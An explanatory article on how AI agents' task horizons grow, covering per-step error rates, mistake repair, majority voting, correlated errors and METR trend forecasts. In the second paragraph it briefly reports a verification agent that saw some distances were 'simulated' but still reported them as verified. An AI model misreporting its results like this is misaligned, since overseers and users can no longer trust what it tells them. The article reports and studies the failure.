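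Extra steps don't help every agent. On 76 of the hardest tasks, Opus's success rate rose from about 10% at step 100 to 65% at step 200. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, had solved one of these tasks by step 100 and solved no more after that. Jang and colleagues estimate that even Opus failed at least 14% of the 200 tasks for reasons other than the step limit. In one run, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for every weekend in May and never wrote the trip summary the user had asked for. Such a run may contain no step that looks like a mistake, which makes the problem hard for the agent to notice.

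Repair requires both noticing a mistake and fixing it. If an agent notices a share *d* of its mistakes and fixes a share *f* of those, it repairs a share *r* = *df* of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues found problems with both steps in their 95 failed runs. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in only seven. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

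Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Returning to an earlier saved state often wouldn't have helped either, because in 56 runs the fault was in something like the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

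These figures understate how well agents repair their mistakes, because the sample leaves out every run that a repair saved. In most of a group of 11 failed runs, the agents did recover from the error that human reviewers had marked as decisive, but then failed because of a different one.

### Repair by voting

A system can also guard against mistakes without recognizing any of them, by doing each step several times and taking the majority answer. With three independent attempts, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

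$$\varepsilon_{3} = 3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

An error rate of 1% per attempt becomes about 0.03% per step. The horizon grows from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the cost.

Voting also makes the horizon grow faster as models improve. The error rate after voting depends on the square of ε, so halving ε makes the horizon four times longer instead of twice as long. If ε halved every seven months, the horizon of a system that always took three votes would still grow exponentially, but it would double every three and a half months.

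Meyerson and colleagues used a stricter rule in their million-step experiment. For each move in the Towers of Hanoi, they kept asking the model until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong. With a single vote per move, it would have essentially no chance of getting all 1,048,575 of the puzzle's moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of votes needed for a task with *s* steps therefore grows roughly in proportion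 to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the task's length.

They chose a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. They also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. The system got every move right. Nearly all the moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

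The method suits tasks that divide into small steps, each of which the model is more likely to get right than wrong. The answers also have to be easy to compare. Two calls that choose the same move give identical answers, but two correct programs rarely match line for line. If each call handles several steps, exact matches become rarer, and the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

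The experiment tested only execution, because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a system that also votes on how to split up the problem. In open-ended work, finding a good way to split up the task may be the hardest part.

If a program or a person can check each part of a task, voting is unnecessary. Consider a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard rate, the agent completes it once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the agent can check its work after every tenth of the task and redo only the parts that failed, each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about twice as much work as a single attempt.

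### When attempts share the same error

Voting helps much less if the attempts tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the model gets 1% of steps wrong, but a tenth of those errors come from steps it gets wrong every time. Three votes then reduce the error rate to about 0.12%, rather than the 0.03% expected if errors were independent, and the horizon is about 560 steps instead of 2,300. More votes can't bring the error rate below 0.1%, so the horizon can't exceed 693 steps.

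Shared errors appeared even in the Towers of Hanoi. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong. On the full puzzle, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and corrected badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may have been critical to the result. They suggest rewording the question for each vote, or using different models, to make errors more independent.

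Voting removes random slips, but it can't fill a gap in what a model can do. GPT-5 failed all six runs on about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, so a vote among those runs would also fail. If a model is right less than half the time and its wrong answers agree, voting makes it worse. With three votes, a 40% chance of being right falls to 35%.

### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

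If agents repaired every mistake, the recovery rate *r* would be 1 and the formula would give an infinite horizon. To reach that by a finite date, horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially. They would do so if the recovery rate started at 50% and rose by ten percentage points each generation, reaching 100% after five generations. But if the unrepaired share halved each generation, the horizon would double each time, which is exponential growth. Better repair therefore makes horizons grow faster than exponentially only if the unrepaired share falls by a larger factor in each generation than in the one before.

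Repairs also have to be short enough that they don't create mistakes faster than they fix them. An agent with a 2% error rate per step makes, on average, 0.02*m* new mistakes during a repair of *m* steps. If repairs take more than 50 steps, each one creates more than one new mistake on average, and the work may never end, even if the agent can fix every mistake.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, treated faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility but also considered ordinary exponential growth. One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do everything people can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. Another is that later doublings may need fewer new skills. An agent that can plan, check and correct its work for a month may already have most of the skills it needs to do so for two months.

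Such growth could be hard to spot at first. In the default setting of the group's later model, each doubling takes 92% as much progress as the last. If the first doubling takes four months and research advances at a steady pace, the first three take 11 months instead of 12. Ten doublings would take 28 months instead of 40, and the horizon would become infinite after 50 months.

### What the data can rule out

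The faster-than-exponential forecast in *AI 2027* has already failed. A commenter on a post by tdo noted that its curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These results don't count against a curve that bends more gently.

METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, using models released from 2019 to March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better than either. A hyperbola has the form

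$$H(T) = \frac{A}{T^{*}-T}$$

and reaches infinity at the date *T*\*. The chain-of-steps formula produces exactly this curve if the rate of unrepaired errors falls by a constant amount each year. The recorded growth shows why the fit is poor. A hyperbola through the horizons of GPT-2 and o3 would have reached infinity less than a day after o3's release. METR's comparison therefore rules out this simple form of runaway growth since 2019, but says little about a gentler acceleration or one that started recently.

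Jonas Moss tested gentler curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The analysis estimates an ability for each model and lets the ability of new models follow one of four paths over time. If ability rises in a straight line, horizons grow exponentially. If it follows an upward-bending quadratic or power-law curve, they grow faster. On the fourth path, ability levels off. All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon are very different:

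| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

These are average dates, with large uncertainty. For the 125-year horizon, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic. The true ranges should be wider, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely constrained that date.

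The analysis mainly used METR's revised data, which cover only recent models. A commenter from METR replied that the older results, going back to GPT-2, would probably fit a straight line or a slight upward bend best. When Moss added those results, the four paths still fitted about equally well. But the trend had a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve captured that kink well.

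A kink in the trend suggests a switch to a faster exponential, while a steady acceleration would bend the trend gradually. The two are hard to tell apart because either would make recent doubling times shorter than the average since 2019. METR's David Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that his best guess, with very low confidence, was a faster exponential with a four-month doubling time. He also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 data points.

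The 2026 measurements have not settled the question. Cotra reports a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. After three doublings, an exponential and the AI Futures Project's curve differ by less than a month. Detecting a difference that small would require measurements that cover many more doublings or are far more precise.

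METR's November update includes the longer tasks needed to test for faster-than-exponential growth, but Newsroom America reports continued exponential growth, which gives no clear sign of anything faster. METR also warns in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Growth could also look exponential if two changes cancelled out, such as faster improvement in agents' ability to repair mistakes and slower growth in compute.

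### What could limit repair?

An agent can't repair a mistake it has no way of noticing. Since *r* can't exceed *d*, the share of mistakes the agent notices, the horizon is at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon\,(1-d)}$$

If 5% of mistakes leave no sign, even perfect repair of the rest makes the horizon only 20 times longer than with no repair. With an error rate of 2% per step, the horizon can't exceed 693 steps. Beyond that limit, horizons can keep growing only if agents make fewer mistakes or get better at noticing them. In 27 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, nothing in the record contradicted the error before the run failed.

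Mistakes are easiest to notice in work that gives quick, clear feedback. An agent can see that a program has crashed, while a poor choice of research question may look fine for months. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, or where they had to seek out information themselves. In METR's November update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. An agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will struggle to repair its own arguments. Recovery rates could therefore approach 100% in programming and remain much lower in work that depends on judgment.

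In long projects, people often get this feedback from a manager or colleague who notices that the work is heading in the wrong direction. METR points out that most months-long work requires collaboration, whereas its tasks are self-contained and involve no exchanges with a person. An agent working under supervision may therefore recover from more mistakes than METR's measurements suggest, though the supervisor would deserve some of the credit.

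The work needed for repairs can also grow faster than the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' two collections of runs, the typical error entered 18% of the way through and became visible only after a further 67% of the run. If fixing such an error means redoing everything built on it, a task ten times as long needs repairs about ten times as long. Repairs would eventually become long enough for each to create more than one new mistake, unless the agent caught errors sooner or made fewer of them. Checking the work at regular intervals avoids this, but only if the checks can detect the errors.

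Even successful repairs cost money. According to Jang and colleagues, 100 steps with Opus 4.6 cost about $2.50 and take about half an hour. An agent that rereads its whole record at every step reads about a hundred times as much text on a task ten times as long, although reusing stored computation makes this cheaper. Models that don't reason before answering also make more mistakes when the record shows their earlier ones. Rein said in 2025 that agents were still at least ten times cheaper than human experts on METR's longer tasks, but he expected very long tasks to become expensive. For long enough tasks, it may be cheaper to pay a person, even if the agent could eventually finish.
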